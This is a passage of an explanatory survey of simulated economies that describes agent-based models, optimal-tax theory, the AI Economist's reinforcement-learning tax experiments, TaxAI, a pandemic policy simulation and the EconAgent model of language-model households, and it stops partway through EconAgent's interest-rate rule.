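# Simulating National Economies with Language-Model Agents

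## What is a simulated economy, and why build one?

A simulated economy is a computer program in which many separate decision-makers work, shop, hire, save and pay taxes. National figures such as output, prices and unemployment come from adding up what they do. Economists call the decision-makers agents and this kind of simulation an agent-based model. An agent can represent a household, a firm, a bank or a government. Fixed formulas, called environment rules, determine what the agents don't choose, such as how far prices rise when goods run short. A researcher can change one thing in the economy, such as the top rate of income tax, then run it again and compare the two runs.

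Since 2023, researchers have used large language models, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to make the agents' choices in simulated economies. This approach borrows from tax theory, economic forecasting and older simulations, and has some of the problems of each.

### Why governments do not experiment with taxes

Medical researchers can test a drug by giving it to half the patients and a placebo to the rest, but a finance ministry can hardly do the same with income tax. A national tax applies to everyone at once, leaving no comparison group, and most voters would think it unfair to charge similar people different rates by lottery. Researchers have run small randomised trials of cash payments, but these cannot show how wages and prices would change if a whole country received them.

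Before-and-after comparisons can also mislead, because people respond to a reform before it begins. American investors rushed to sell assets in 1986, ahead of a higher tax on capital gains, so comparing sales in that year and the next would exaggerate the tax's lasting effect. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2021), a project that trained simulated workers and a simulated government together, gives similar reasons for using simulation and adds that real tax experiments raise ethical questions.

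### The established tools

Most academic macroeconomics rests on what Delli Gatti, Fagiolo and colleagues, in *Agent-based Models*, call a dynamic stochastic general equilibrium skeleton. In its textbook form, one representative household stands in for the whole population. It chooses the path of work, spending and saving that brings it the most satisfaction over its lifetime, its forecasts are right on average, and prices settle where supply equals demand. Random shocks, to technology for example, then disturb the economy. In the "real business cycle" version prices move freely, while in the "New Keynesian" version firms are slow to change them. The modeller has to solve the model mathematically, which limits how many assumptions it can include. One result is that the textbook version, with its single household, has no inequality and is of little use for questions about redistribution. Later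 versions with many unequal households handle these questions better but are much harder to solve.

Microsimulation estimates how a change in tax law would affect individual households. An analyst takes records on a large sample of real households, including their earnings, children and rents, and a program calculates what each would owe under the current law and under a proposed one. Scaling the results up to the population shows who gains, who loses and what the treasury collects. Guy Orcutt and co-workers pioneered the approach around 1961. Axtell and Farmer (2025), in *Agent-Based Modeling in Economics and Finance*, note that it survives mainly as a policy tool, with the Urban-Brookings tax model as one example. The simplest version assumes that households earn the same amount when their tax rate rises. Analysts can add a change in earnings, but they have to get its size from another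 source.

In agent-based models, the responses are part of the program, traditionally as rules that the researcher writes by hand. A typical rule, from Axtell and Farmer, is "lower prices by 5% if inventory exceeds target levels". *Agent-based macroeconomics* (Lengnick, 2013) uses such rules to simulate a deliberately small economy with 1,000 households, 100 firms and no government or central bank. Each household buys from seven firms and works for at most one. A firm raises its wage by a random amount of up to 1.9 percent if it failed to fill a vacancy last month, and lowers it if it has had no trouble hiring for two years. If its stocks fall below a quarter of last month's sales, the firm looks for another worker and considers raising its price. Once a month, a household may compare one of its usual firms with a new one, and it switches if the new one is at least 1 percent cheaper.

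Lengnick ran this economy for 500 simulated years. Nobody in it knows the general price level or aims at full employment, yet unemployment stayed between 0 and 4.3 percent, and in 95 percent of months less than 0.03 percent of planned purchases went unfilled. Output also rose and fell in cycles without the outside shocks that equilibrium models need to produce a recession. Lengnick acknowledges that the method gives modellers enormous freedom in choosing the rules, so existing models differ widely and often grow so complex that nobody can tell which rule caused which result.

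The CATS model shows how much a single rule can affect a simulated economy. The name stands for "Complex AdapTive System" (Delli Gatti, Desiderio and colleagues, 2011, *Macroeconomics from the Bottom-up*), and Dosi and Roventini (2017), in *Agent-Based Macroeconomics and Classical Political Economy*, count it among three leading families of agent-based macroeconomic models. In the version by Assenza, Delli Gatti and Grazzini (2014), in *Emergent Dynamics of a Macroeconomic Agent Based Model with Capital and Credit*, shoppers visit a few firms at random and start with the cheapest, and a bank charges financially fragile firms more for loans. The interaction between firms that make machines and firms that make consumer goods can produce a long slump and then a steep recovery. *Tipping points in macroeconomic Agent Based models* (2013) analysed an earlier model from the same group and found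 that it jumps abruptly between two states, one with low unemployment and one with high. A gap between the speeds at which firms hire and fire triggers the jump, and a modeller might easily have set those speeds without much thought.

The usual test of an artificial economy is whether it reproduces stylised facts, which are broad regularities found in many real economies. Two common ones are the Phillips curve and Okun's law. The Phillips curve is the tendency of inflation to run high when unemployment is low. Okun's law is the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises, by roughly 2 percent for each extra percentage point of unemployment in American data. The Taylor rule often appears alongside them, but it is a formula for setting a central bank's interest rate, not a pattern that emerges from the agents' behaviour. In John Taylor's 1993 version, the interest rate equals 2 percent,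 plus inflation, plus half the amount by which inflation exceeds a 2 percent target, plus half the percentage by which output exceeds its trend. With inflation at 4 percent and output on trend, the rule gives a rate of 7 percent.

### The Lucas critique

Whichever tool they use, economists need to know how people respond to policy, and they can estimate this from past data. In 1976 the American economist Robert Lucas argued that such estimates can be badly wrong. People decide how much to spend and invest partly by guessing what policy will be, so a relation estimated under one policy may break when the policy changes. This argument is called the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas granted that the large statistical models of the day forecast well in the short term. But those forecasts rely on people carrying on as before, and a new policy gives people a reason to change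 their behavior.

One of his examples is the investment tax credit, which lets a firm subtract part of the price of a new machine from its tax bill. The best estimates of the time, by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, treated every tax change as permanent, but governments often want the credit as a temporary stimulus. A firm that knows the credit will soon end has an extra reason to buy now, because next year its machine will be worth the full price again. Under a permanent credit there is no rush, since machines will be just as cheap next year.

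Lucas worked out how much this matters. Let q be the chance that a credit appears next year if there is none now, and p the chance that an existing credit continues. Let r be the firm's cost of capital and d the rate at which machines wear out. When the credit switches on, the extra investment is proportional to

1 + r + (q − p)(1 − d)

Lucas took r = 0.14 and d = 0.15. For a credit that is rare but lasting (q near 0, p near 1), the expression equals 0.29. For one that constantly comes and goes (q near 1, p near 0), it equals 1.99, about seven times as much. A credit that is absent for five years on average and then lasts one year gives 1.31, or 4.5 times the value for the lasting credit. An economist with flawless statistics who assumed the credit was permanent would therefore have missed most of the stimulus. The exact ratios depend on the assumption that firms adjust fully within a year,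 and Lucas expected realistic delays to shrink the gap somewhat.

The same problem arises with household spending and the Phillips curve. Stanford University's *The Lucas Critique*, a set of lecture slides, gives the example of a permanent tax cut. People who understand that the cut will last raise their spending at once, while an equation fitted to the ordinary ups and downs of income predicts a slower rise. For the Phillips curve, Lucas showed that past data can show a steady trade-off between inflation and output even in an economy where a lasting rise in inflation would not raise output, because sellers would come to expect it.

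### The optimal-tax problem

Much of the work on simulated economies is about finding the best income tax. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) traces the dominant approach to this problem to James Mirrlees and Peter Diamond in the 1970s. In Mirrlees's model, people differ in skill, so an hour of work might earn one person $100 and another $15. Each person weighs income after tax against the effort of earning it. A government that wanted to redistribute would ideally tax skill, because people can't lower that tax by working less. But it sees only income, and an income of $60,000 may belong to a skilled person working short hours or a less skilled person working long hours. If the tax on high incomes is too steep, skilled people work fewer hours and pay the same tax as the less skilled.

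To rank one tax schedule above another, the government (called the planner in this literature) also needs a social welfare function, a rule that turns everyone's well-being into a single number. A simulation can't determine which rule is right. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's satisfaction. It favours some redistribution because an extra dollar adds less satisfaction for the rich. If satisfaction grows with the logarithm of spending, a common assumption, an extra dollar adds one twenty-fifth as much for someone who spends 25 times as much as a neighbour. Zheng and colleagues also use the product of equality and productivity. Under that rule, an economy with output of 100 and an equality score of 0.6 gets 60, while one with output of 80 and a score of 0.8 gets 64, so the planner would choose the second even though its output is a fifth lower.

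Emmanuel Saez turned the problem into a usable formula in 2001. At any given income, the best marginal tax rate (the share of the next dollar that goes in tax) is

T' = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a e)

Here T' is the marginal rate. G is the weight society puts on an extra dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar of public money. If G = 0, society cares about the rich only as a source of revenue. The parameter a describes how thin the income distribution is above that point, and a higher value means fewer very large incomes. The elasticity of taxable income, e, is the percentage by which reported income rises when the share people keep after tax rises by 1 percent.

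The formula for top earners follows from considering a tiny increase in the top rate, t. Each top taxpayer pays more on income above the threshold z, which on average is m − z, where m is the mean top income. But each also reports slightly less income, which reduces revenue in proportion to e × m × t / (1 − t). The best rate is where the gain equals the loss. Since a at the top equals m / (m − z), this gives t = 1 / (1 + a e), the Saez formula with G = 0. In the United States in 2007, the richest 1 percent began at about $400,000 and averaged about $1.2 million, so a = 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5. With a mid-range estimate of e = 0.25, the top rate is 1 / 1.375, or 73 percent.

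That figure is only as accurate as the estimate of e. With an estimate of 0.57, based on income after deductions, the formula gives 54 percent; with 0.17, based on income before deductions, it gives 80 percent. The theory also assumes that everyone decides once, with no trading and no later years to shift income into. These limitations are much of the reason to build a simulation, where a researcher can raise the rate, watch what the agents do over many periods, and estimate the elasticity from the results. Those results depend on how the agents make decisions.

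### How should a simulated person decide?

Suppose the tax on each additional dollar of income rises from 20 to 30 cents, and the program must determine how much a nurse named Maria will now work.

With hand-written rules, the researcher decides in advance how Maria responds. If the rule contains an elasticity of 0.25 and Maria keeps 12.5 percent less of each extra dollar, her earnings drop by about 3 percent. Anyone can check the rule, but it can't produce a response the researcher didn't build into it.

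With a trained network, the researcher specifies what Maria wants, typically more money after tax and less work, but not how she behaves. A neural network (a program with many adjustable numbers) tries out different choices over many simulated years and shifts towards those that score well, a method called reinforcement learning. Zheng and colleagues prefer it to hand-written rules, which they consider ad hoc and rigid. They also argue that it avoids the Lucas critique because the agents adapt to each new tax, but this holds for real people only to the extent that the written goal matches what they want. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, warns that the algorithms are brittle, react strongly to small technical settings, and can settle on a poor strategy without any sign of a problem.

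A language-model agent acts on a written description of its situation. For example, its prompt might be: "You are Maria, 34, a nurse with two children. You earn $4,200 a month and have $3,000 in savings. From next month, tax on each extra dollar you earn rises from 20 to 30 cents. Give the hours you will work per week and the share of your income you will spend." Maria's age, job and family make up the persona. The model might return "38 hours, 85 percent", perhaps with a line about childcare costs. The program extracts the two numbers, applies the environment rules to all the agents' answers to compute new prices and wages, and writes next month's prompt.

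In this case, nobody has written a rule or even a goal for Maria. The model generates her reply from patterns it learned from a huge body of human writing, much of it by people describing their work, money and worries. Her reply can therefore take account of childcare, which a formula with one elasticity would leave out. But people do not always act as they write, and the writing also includes economics textbooks, so her reply may reflect theory rather than real behavior. A researcher who sees Maria drop to 38 hours also cannot look up the reason in the code.

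## What did the AI Economist do?

The AI Economist was a project at Salesforce Research, part of the American software company Salesforce, that ran from 2020 to 2022. Stephan Zheng, Alexander Trott and their co-authors built small simulated economies and used reinforcement learning to train the workers and the government that taxed them simultaneously. Each worker was a neural network that started out acting at random, with no built-in knowledge of people or economics. The project did not use language models, but researchers have since used it as a baseline for households run by them.

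The first version of the team's work, published in April 2020, included an experiment with human players. The final version, published in *Science Advances* in May 2022, has a wider range of simulations and a stronger benchmark, but no human players.

### Training workers and a government together

Every worker in these economies tries to raise its own utility, a score that goes up with money after tax and down with effort. The planner tries to raise social welfare. It sets a marginal tax rate for each of seven income brackets and pays the revenue back to the workers in equal shares. It can choose any rate from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 5, which gives 21 rates per bracket and about 1.8 billion possible tax schedules.

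The planner ought to judge a schedule by how workers behave once they have adapted to it. Economists call the solution to this kind of problem a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader (here the planner) picks the best policy, knowing that the followers (the workers) will respond in their own interest. Training the workers under each of the 1.8 billion possible schedules until they stopped improving, then comparing the welfare, would have been impractical, so the team trained both sides at once. In this two-level learning, the workers adapt to the taxes while the planner adapts the taxes to the workers.

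Learning at two levels is unstable because each side keeps changing the other's problem. A worker may learn a plan that is worthwhile when the tax is 20 percent and then find that it isn't at 80 percent. The planner judges its rates by how workers respond, but half-trained workers respond badly to good and bad rates alike. The worst outcome is an economy in which nobody works. Most actions take effort and few bring in money, so an untrained worker that acts at random loses utility, and a high tax on its rare earnings makes the loss worse. The network then learns to stand still, so the worker never discovers that work can be worthwhile.

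Zheng and colleagues used two remedies. The first was a curriculum, in which the problem starts easy and gets harder. For the first 50 million steps of training there was no tax, and the cost of effort rose gradually. Taxes came in during a second phase of a billion steps, with a cap on the marginal rate that rose from 10 percent to 100 percent. The second remedy was to make the early tax rates random by giving the planner a bonus for being unpredictable, so that the workers learned to respond to a wide range of tax schedules. As the bonus shrank, the planner chose rates less randomly, and welfare started to rise from about 30 million steps. When the team removed the bonus too quickly, the planner failed to improve, because it was getting misleading feedback from workers who had not yet learned to respond well. Even with both remedies, welfare swung up and down early in training, and no theorem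 guarantees that the process ends at the Stackelberg equilibrium.

### A one-step economy with a known answer

The team first tried the method on a problem that economists had already solved. In this economy 100 workers each choose once how many hours to work, and they do not trade. A worker's skill is its hourly wage, which ranges from 1.24 to 159.1. In the version that Zheng and colleagues released in 2021, a worker who puts in l hours gets

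utility = income after tax − 0.0005 × l^3.5

where income after tax includes the worker's share of the redistributed revenue. The second term grows quickly, so each extra hour hurts more than the one before. A worker does best by stopping where the after-tax pay for the last hour equals the extra effort it costs. With wage w and a flat tax rate t, that happens when (1 − t)w = 0.00175 × l^2.5, or

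l = ((1 − t)w / 0.00175)^0.4

A worker with a skill of 10 therefore works about 31.8 hours without tax and earns 318. At a flat tax rate of 50 percent, the same worker works 24.1 hours and earns 241. This calculation leaves out the hundredth of its own tax that the worker gets back. The exponent, 0.4, is the elasticity of taxable income, and it is the same at every skill level.

The Saez formula was designed for this sort of economy. The planner was not given the formula, but it learned a tax schedule that closely matched the Saez schedule and produced nearly the same welfare. Welfare was much lower with no taxes or with a simplified version of the US federal income tax. So the training can find the right answer in a case where that answer is known. But this case is easy, because no worker's choice of hours affects anyone else's best choice.

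### A world of wood, stone and houses

Most of the results come from a second economy called Gather-Trade-Build, in which four workers move around a 25-by-25 grid or ten workers around a 40-by-40 grid. Wood and stone appear at random on certain squares. A worker can use one unit of each to build a house, which earns it between 10 and 30 coins depending on its building skill, or sell the materials to other workers for up to 10 coins per unit. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. The planner sets tax rates at the start of each year and collects the tax at the end. It can see what everyone owns and what they earned the year before, but not their skill, so it faces the problem that Mirrlees described.

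Each extra coin adds less utility as a worker gets richer. In the 2021 version, a worker's utility is (C^0.77 − 1) / 0.77 minus its total effort, where C is the number of coins it has. Moving or picking something up takes 0.21 units of effort, a trade 0.05 and building a house 2.1. For a worker with 1,000 coins, another coin adds about 0.2 units of utility, so a house that pays 20 coins adds about 4.1, more than the 2.1 units of effort it takes to build. At a marginal tax rate of 70 percent, the worker keeps 6 of the 20 coins and, in a four-worker economy, gets back a quarter of the 14 it pays in tax. Those 9.5 coins add about 1.9 units, less than the effort of building, so the worker stops building even if it already has the wood and stone.

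The team trained planners on two definitions of welfare. One is the product of equality and productivity. Productivity is the total number of coins, and equality is based on the Gini index, a measure of inequality, rescaled so that 1 means everyone has the same and 0 means one worker has everything. The other adds up workers' utility, or satisfaction, weighting each worker by the inverse of its money, so a worker with 100 coins counts ten times as much as one with 1,000. Zheng and colleagues call this definition "utilitarian", though the textbook utilitarian rule weights everyone equally. In the 2020 version, they used that word only for equal weights.

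The workers specialised without being assigned jobs. Those with low building skill gathered materials and sold them, while those with high skill bought materials and built houses. Economic theory predicts this, though the team had made it likely by paying some workers up to three times as much per house as others.

The workers also learned to cut their tax bills by moving income between years. Suppose, for example, that the tax rate is 50 percent on income between 40 and 160 coins and 10 percent on everything else. A worker who earns 160 coins every year pays 64 a year, or 128 over two years. A worker who earns 320 in one year and nothing in the next pays only 80. This works only when rates fall at higher incomes, and the workers did not do it under the US-style schedule, where rates keep rising. Zheng and co-authors call it tax gaming rather than tax evasion, because the workers cannot hide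 income. The planner lost revenue to tax gaming but still raised more than any other tax system the team tried.

In the world with four workers, the learned taxes beat the Saez tax by 8 percent on the utilitarian measure and by 12 percent on equality times productivity. With ten workers, the gains were 2 percent and 8.6 percent. The drop from 8 to 2 percent gives some reason to doubt that the gain would hold in an economy of millions, though two sizes of economy, on different maps, are too few to establish a trend.

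The learned schedule for four workers looks unlike real income taxes. On average, its highest marginal rates fall on incomes between 39 and 160 coins, and its lowest on the brackets either side, from 9 to 39 and from 160 to 510. One coin stands for $1,000, so the highest rates would fall on people earning roughly $39,000 to $160,000. Under this schedule the least skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trade, and the transfer from the most skilled worker to the others was 46 percent larger. A likely reason, which Zheng and colleagues found in 2020, is that the best builder bought more wood and stone from the others under the learned tax, which spread its income to them, while under the Saez tax it spent more time collecting its own.

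### The elasticity puzzle

Economists normally estimate the elasticity in the Saez formula from data on taxes and incomes. Zheng and colleagues did the same inside their simulation. They taxed the four workers at a range of flat rates, recorded total income each time, and got an elasticity of about 0.87. Then they tried many values in the formula, retraining the workers for each one. Welfare was highest at an elasticity of about 3.

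The gap makes a large difference to the top tax rate. With G = 0 (no weight on extra income for the rich) and a = 1.5, the American figure for the spread of top incomes, an elasticity of 0.87 gives a top rate of 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 0.87), or 43 percent. An elasticity of 3 gives 1 / (1 + 1.5 × 3), or 18 percent. The simulated economy has its own values of G and a, so these are not the rates its workers faced, but they show how far off the formula's rate can be even when the elasticity is carefully measured.

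Trade seems to be most of the explanation. The formula assumes that when one person responds to a tax, nobody else's income changes. In Gather-Trade-Build, a higher rate on incomes between 204 and 510 coins directly affects only the best builder. But that builder then buys less wood and stone, prices fall, and the two least skilled workers earn less, although their own tax rates have not changed. A high top rate therefore does more damage than the builder's own income shows. Setting the elasticity to 3 compensates for the missing trade by lowering the formula's rates, but it does not describe the workers' behaviour any better. Income shifting between years may also contribute.

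It is unclear how much of this carries over to real economies. In a market of four agents, one skilled builder is the main customer for the others, so its decisions move prices a lot. A high earner in a real economy is one customer among millions, although high earners as a group could still have a similar effect.

The Saez benchmark is also at a disadvantage in this world because the team capped building skill, so there are no extremely high incomes. Without them, the formula produces tax rates that fall as income rises, whereas it tends to produce rising rates with the long tail of very high incomes found in real economies. Beating the formula in Gather-Trade-Build is therefore weak evidence about whether a learned schedule would beat it in the United States.

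### The experiment with human players

In 2020 Zheng and colleagues tested a learned tax schedule on people. In that year's simulations, the planner had scored 16 percent higher than the Saez tax on equality times productivity. Compared with no tax, it raised equality by 47 percent and lowered output by 11 percent. The Saez tax used an elasticity estimated from the simulated data, which the team later found to work poorly. Later versions used the best-performing elasticity instead, which may partly explain why they reported a smaller gain of 12 percent.

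The team recruited players in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They played in groups of four, with each player controlling one worker in the same kind of world. Each group played four five-minute games in random order, one under each tax system (no tax, the US-style tax, the Saez tax and a learned schedule nicknamed "Camelback" for its shape). Players received $5 plus a bonus of up to $10 that depended on their utility, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

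The human game was simpler than the simulated one. The team removed trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, and made building the only action that cost effort. People earned much less than the trained networks, so the team divided the tax bracket boundaries by three. The screen showed players how many more houses would be worth building that tax year, which nudged them towards the choices a rational agent would make.

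In the first batch, with 58 players, the learned schedule did about as well as the Saez and US-style taxes on equality times productivity. Only its lead over the untaxed economy was statistically significant. In the second batch, with 57 players, it significantly beat all three alternatives on welfare weighted towards poorer players.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern among people was similar to the pattern among the trained networks, and they call the results encouraging, which seems generous. The planner was trained to maximize equality times productivity, and on that measure its 16 percent lead over the Saez tax disappeared among people. Its clear win came on a different measure, in a different batch of games. The analysis also left out 14 of the 125 games because total output was below 1,000 coins. This cut-off was meant to remove games with connection problems or idle players,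 but taxes can also lower output, so it could have removed some of the worst results of a bad tax. And because the experiment had no trade, it could not test the mechanism that seems to explain most of the simulated gain. The evidence for the later versions comes only from simulation.

### How seriously to take the results

The most common criticism of this kind of work is that people are not rational agents who maximise a formula. Zheng and colleagues reply that rationality is a useful benchmark and a fair assumption for taxes, where the stakes are high and people face the same decision every year. Their own experiment provides some evidence against the assumption, because some human players used houses to wall off resources or trapped other players in corners, which the trained networks did not do. But those players had only a few short games to learn, while that year's networks had hundreds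 of millions of training steps. Real taxpayers have decades to learn, and the richest have accountants, so the assumption may be more accurate for high earners than the experiment suggests.

The simulated economy's small size is harder to justify. It has no firms, unemployment or banks, and the coins paid for houses come from outside it. With only four workers, each also gets back a quarter of its own tax, so a 40 percent rate is effectively 30 percent. Taxpayers in real countries get no such discount. The team does not dispute these limits, and writes that its conclusions are not meant for the real world and that more realistic simulations would have to come first.

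Nobody can explain why the learned schedules look the way they do. In one set of ten-worker maps, water divides the map and only the top half has wood. When the two best builders start in the top half, the planner trained on equality times productivity sets lower rates on incomes of 204 to 510 coins than on incomes below 84. When they start in the bottom half, it does the reverse. Zheng and colleagues say it is "not possible to provide an intuitive explanation" and treat the variation as a sign that the method adapts well. As evidence that the schedules are not random, they report that training runs with different random seeds produced similar schedules on the same map and objective (a median distance of 0.15 on their measure) and much less similar ones across different maps and objectives (0.57). But a schedule that exploits some quirk of the map would also come out the same every time.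 Without an explanation, a finance minister couldn't tell whether a schedule was good policy or the result of a bug, and couldn't defend it to voters.

The ranking of tax systems depends on the definition of welfare. The Saez tax always beat the US-style tax on the utilitarian measure, while the US-style tax often won on equality times productivity, especially with ten workers. The learned tax came first on both measures, but only because the team trained a separate planner for each. The team considers the ability to optimise for any measure an advantage of the method, and as engineering it is. A lobby group could also use it to pick the measure that favours its preferred tax and present the result as the finding of a neutral machine. Zheng and colleagues raise a similar worry, that someone could use a future version to increase inequality and hide behind the AI system's results.

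### TaxAI: more households and a standard model

Later projects tried to make the approach more realistic. *TaxAI* (Mi, Xia and colleagues, 2024) replaced the wood and stone with the Bewley-Aiyagari model, which economists use to study inequality. Its households differ in wealth and productivity. Their productivity changes unpredictably and they cannot borrow, so they save to protect themselves against bad years. A single firm turns labour and capital into goods, and a financial intermediary channels households' savings to the firm and the government.

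Each household chooses how many hours to work and what share of its money to save. The government chooses five numbers: the average level and steepness of an income tax and of a wealth tax, and public spending as a share of output. Each household sees only the wage, its own situation, and averages for the richest 10 percent and the poorest 50 percent. The starting conditions come from the US Federal Reserve's 2022 Survey of Consumer Finances. Mi and co-authors ran the model with up to 10,000 households, compared with a maximum of ten in the AI Economist, but only two of the seven learning algorithms they tried produced results at that size.

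Mi and colleagues also report that the households learned to avoid tax. They compared households trained with one of the algorithms with households that acted at random or followed a plan found by a genetic algorithm, an older search method that repeatedly varies the best plans so far. The trained households paid the least tax and had the highest utility, because they worked and spent less. The researchers sometimes call this tax evasion, but nothing in the results involves hiding income. Working and spending less is the ordinary response to taxation, which the elasticity in the Saez formula measures.

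TaxAI's results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. When the government's goal was to maximize social welfare for 100 households, one algorithm reached a welfare score of 3,722 with output per head of 2.8 million. Another, under the same rules, scored 1,945 with output per head of 17 million. A researcher who had tried only one algorithm would have missed this difference. When the goal was output and there were only ten households, the genetic algorithm reached about five times the output of the best learning algorithm, but it gave no result with 1,000 households or more.

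In a 2025 follow-up by Mi and others, each of 1,000 households responds to the population as a whole rather than to every other household separately. According to Rawat, the learned policy produced four times the output per head of the Saez tax and nineteen times that of the 2022 US federal income tax. No real tax reform has come close to a nineteen-fold rise in output, so starting a model from survey data evidently does not make its responses to policy realistic.

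### Applying the method to the pandemic

The AI Economist team had already tried working with real data in *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (Trott, Srinivasa et al., 2021), which used two-level learning to study the US response to COVID-19. The followers are the 50 states and Washington, D.C., each of which sets the strictness of its restrictions on a ten-point scale. The leader is the federal government, which pays every resident between $0 and $55 a day. Stricter rules slow the virus but raise unemployment. Federal payments reduce the economic harm, which makes states more willing to be strict, but the government has to borrow the money.

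The team estimated the effects of restrictions from 2020 data on deaths, unemployment and state rules. Each government's welfare is a weighted average of a health score and an economic score. For the main comparison, the team chose the weights most favourable to the real policies. The learned policies were stricter than the real ones early in the pandemic and then relaxed faster. In the simulation, they led to fewer deaths and higher average unemployment. Federal welfare was 4.7 percent higher than under the real policies, and 33 of the 51 state-level governments had higher welfare.

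Federal payments fell from $630 billion to about $35 billion. The simulation treats everyone in a state alike, so it does not capture that a cheque is worth more to someone who has just lost a job than to someone still at work. That omission helps explain why the planner paid out so little. When the team quadrupled the weight that the federal government put on health relative to the economy, payments rose to $4.4 trillion because they had become a way to get states to be strict.

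This model's decisions are easier to explain than those in the tax simulations. Instead of a deep neural network, each state uses a simple formula that multiplies current conditions, such as the number of infections, by fixed weights, and the totals determine how likely it is to pick each level of strictness. Anyone can read the weights and see that more infections push a state towards stricter rules, while more recoveries and vaccinations push it towards looser ones. The weights also show that states relaxed their rules partly because time had passed, regardless of how the epidemic was going. Trott and colleagues point out that a user could spot this flaw and remove it, which would be far harder with a deep network.

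They also tested the learned policies against errors in their estimates by making unemployment and infections respond more or less strongly to restrictions. The policies kept their advantage except when the responses changed a lot. The test did not cover effects the model leaves out. In the model, infections never cross state lines, and restrictions of the same strictness work as well after a year as on the first day, although Trott and colleagues note that people may tire of following the rules. When they ran the real policies through the model for 2021, it accounted for 54 percent of the variation in unemployment and 35 percent of the variation in deaths. The learned policies also had the benefit of hindsight, because the team trained them in simulations that began on the first day of the pandemic but used estimates based on data from all of 2020.

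The team calls the work a proof of concept and does not endorse using the learned policies. This version of the AI Economist still assumes, as the first did, that every decision-maker does whatever best serves a goal the researchers wrote down. Trott and colleagues accept that real people have biases, such as giving too much weight to recent events, and that standard goals may describe them poorly. They would like to train agents on records of how individuals behave, but they consider collecting enough of that data an open problem.

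## How does a language-model household make decisions?

Language models offered a way around the shortage of data on individual behaviour, because AI companies had already trained them on enormous amounts of text by and about ordinary people. Li, Gao and colleagues at Tsinghua University were among the first to build a whole economy around a language model, in *Large Language Model-Empowered Agents for Simulating Macroeconomic Activities* (2023). They published the final version as *EconAgent* (2024). Later projects have extended its economy, rerun it with newer models or compared their own economies with it.

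EconAgent simulates 100 American households over 20 years, one month at a time. For each household, the program sends a prompt to GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that also ran ChatGPT, and gets back two numbers: how willing the household is to work, and how much of its money it wants to spend. The program uses the environment's rules to determine everything else. A full run takes about two hours and costs about $30.

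### Why use a language model?

Giving households different characters is laborious with hand-written rules. One of the rules that Li and colleagues used for comparison, based on Lengnick's model, sets spending like this:

share spent = (price / (savings + income))^0.1

If goods cost $30 each, a household with $7,500 spends 58 percent of it, and one with $75,000 spends 46 percent. Households with the same money behave identically, whether they are a student or a couple near retirement. To make them behave differently, a researcher would have to add a parameter for age and find evidence for its value. The AI Economist's trained networks can take in much more information, but they need retraining for each new economy.

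A researcher can change a language-model agent's occupation from nurse to truck driver by editing a few words of the prompt, and can add a new influence, such as a rise in rents, by adding a sentence. This doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as a real truck driver would. The researcher can also ask the agent for its reasons. *What People Almost Did* (2026), which proposes ways to evaluate simulated people, mentions both advantages, noting that the agent needs no written-out decision rules and can report what it weighed before acting.

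### One month in one household

EconAgent would describe Maria, the 34-year-old nurse, only by her name, age and job, leaving out her two children. Li and colleagues had the language model invent the names. They drew the ages from the US population aged 18 to 60 in 2018, and the hourly wages from a distribution that matches American incomes that year. They then split the wages into ten bands and had the language model suggest ten job titles for each. Households age one year per simulated year, so one that starts at 60 is 80 by the end, and the simulation has no pensions.

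Maria earns $25 an hour and always works 168 hours a month, so her monthly wage is $4,200. Her prompt includes this figure and what she spent, paid in tax and got back from the government last month. It also includes the price of goods, her savings of $3,000, the interest rate and a short description of the tax system. Li and colleagues added economic terms, such as "shortage" when households could not buy all they wanted, so that the model would apply economic principles. The prompt ends by asking the model to consider living costs, hopes for the future and economic trends when it decides. The team calls all this information about the household and its surroundings the perception module.

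The memory module adds last month's prompt and reply, so the new prompt includes Maria's previous decision. Every three months, the program also prompts the model to reflect on the quarter and draw conclusions about the labour, goods and financial markets. In one example, the model wrote that wages and prices had fallen, that interest rates had stayed at 3 percent, and that the quarter showed "the need for careful financial planning", which reads more like general financial advice than a household's own thinking.

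The model replies with two numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose Maria's are 0.96 and 0.40. The first is her propensity to work, which the program treats as a probability. A random draw gives her a 96 percent chance of working the full month and a 4 percent chance of not working at all. She can't cut her week from 40 hours to 38. The second number is her propensity to consume, the share of her savings and income together that she wants to spend. (The marginal propensity to consume, which economists measure more often, is the share of an *extra* dollar that a household spends.)

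Suppose Maria works and earns $4,200 this month. EconAgent uses the 2018 federal tax schedule, under which a single person pays 10 percent on roughly the first $794 of monthly income, 12 percent on income from there to $3,225, and 22 percent on the next slice. Maria owes $586. The government then divides all the revenue equally among the households. If each share is $886, Maria has $4,500 after tax and redistribution, or $7,500 with her savings. She spends 40 percent of that, or $3,000, on 100 units of "essential goods", the only product on sale, at $30 each.

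### From 100 replies to prices and interest rates

An hour of work produces one unit of goods, whoever does it. A surgeon and a cleaner therefore add the same amount to output per hour, although their wages differ. If 95 households work, they make 15,960 units. With 40 units left over from the month before, the stock is 16,000.

Suppose the households together want to buy 12,000 units. The program calculates the imbalance between demand and stock as

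imbalance = (demand − stock) / (the larger of the two)

which here is −4,000 / 16,000, or −0.25. The price then changes by a random amount between zero and 0.10 times the imbalance, so it falls by up to 2.5 percent, from $30 to no less than $29.25. Wages change by a random amount between zero and 0.05 times the imbalance, with a separate draw for each household. Maria's monthly wage falls by up to 1.25 percent, to no less than $4,147.50. If demand were 16,000 and the stock 12,000, the same formulas would raise prices and wages by up to those percentages. Households would then shop in random order until the goods ran out, and the last ones would go without.

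These rules determine a lot before any household makes a decision. Prices move about twice as far as wages on average, so a glut tends to make working households better off and a shortage tends to make them worse off. Gluts also build up, because the 4,000 unsold units stay in stock. If 95 households work again next month and demand is unchanged, the imbalance grows to −0.40 and the price can fall by up to 4 percent. The formula also limits monthly price changes to 10 percent, which makes runaway inflation harder to produce.

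At the start of each year, a bank sets the interest rate with a version of the Taylor rule:

rate = 1% + 2% + 0.5 × (inflation − 2%) + 0.5 × (4% − unemployment)

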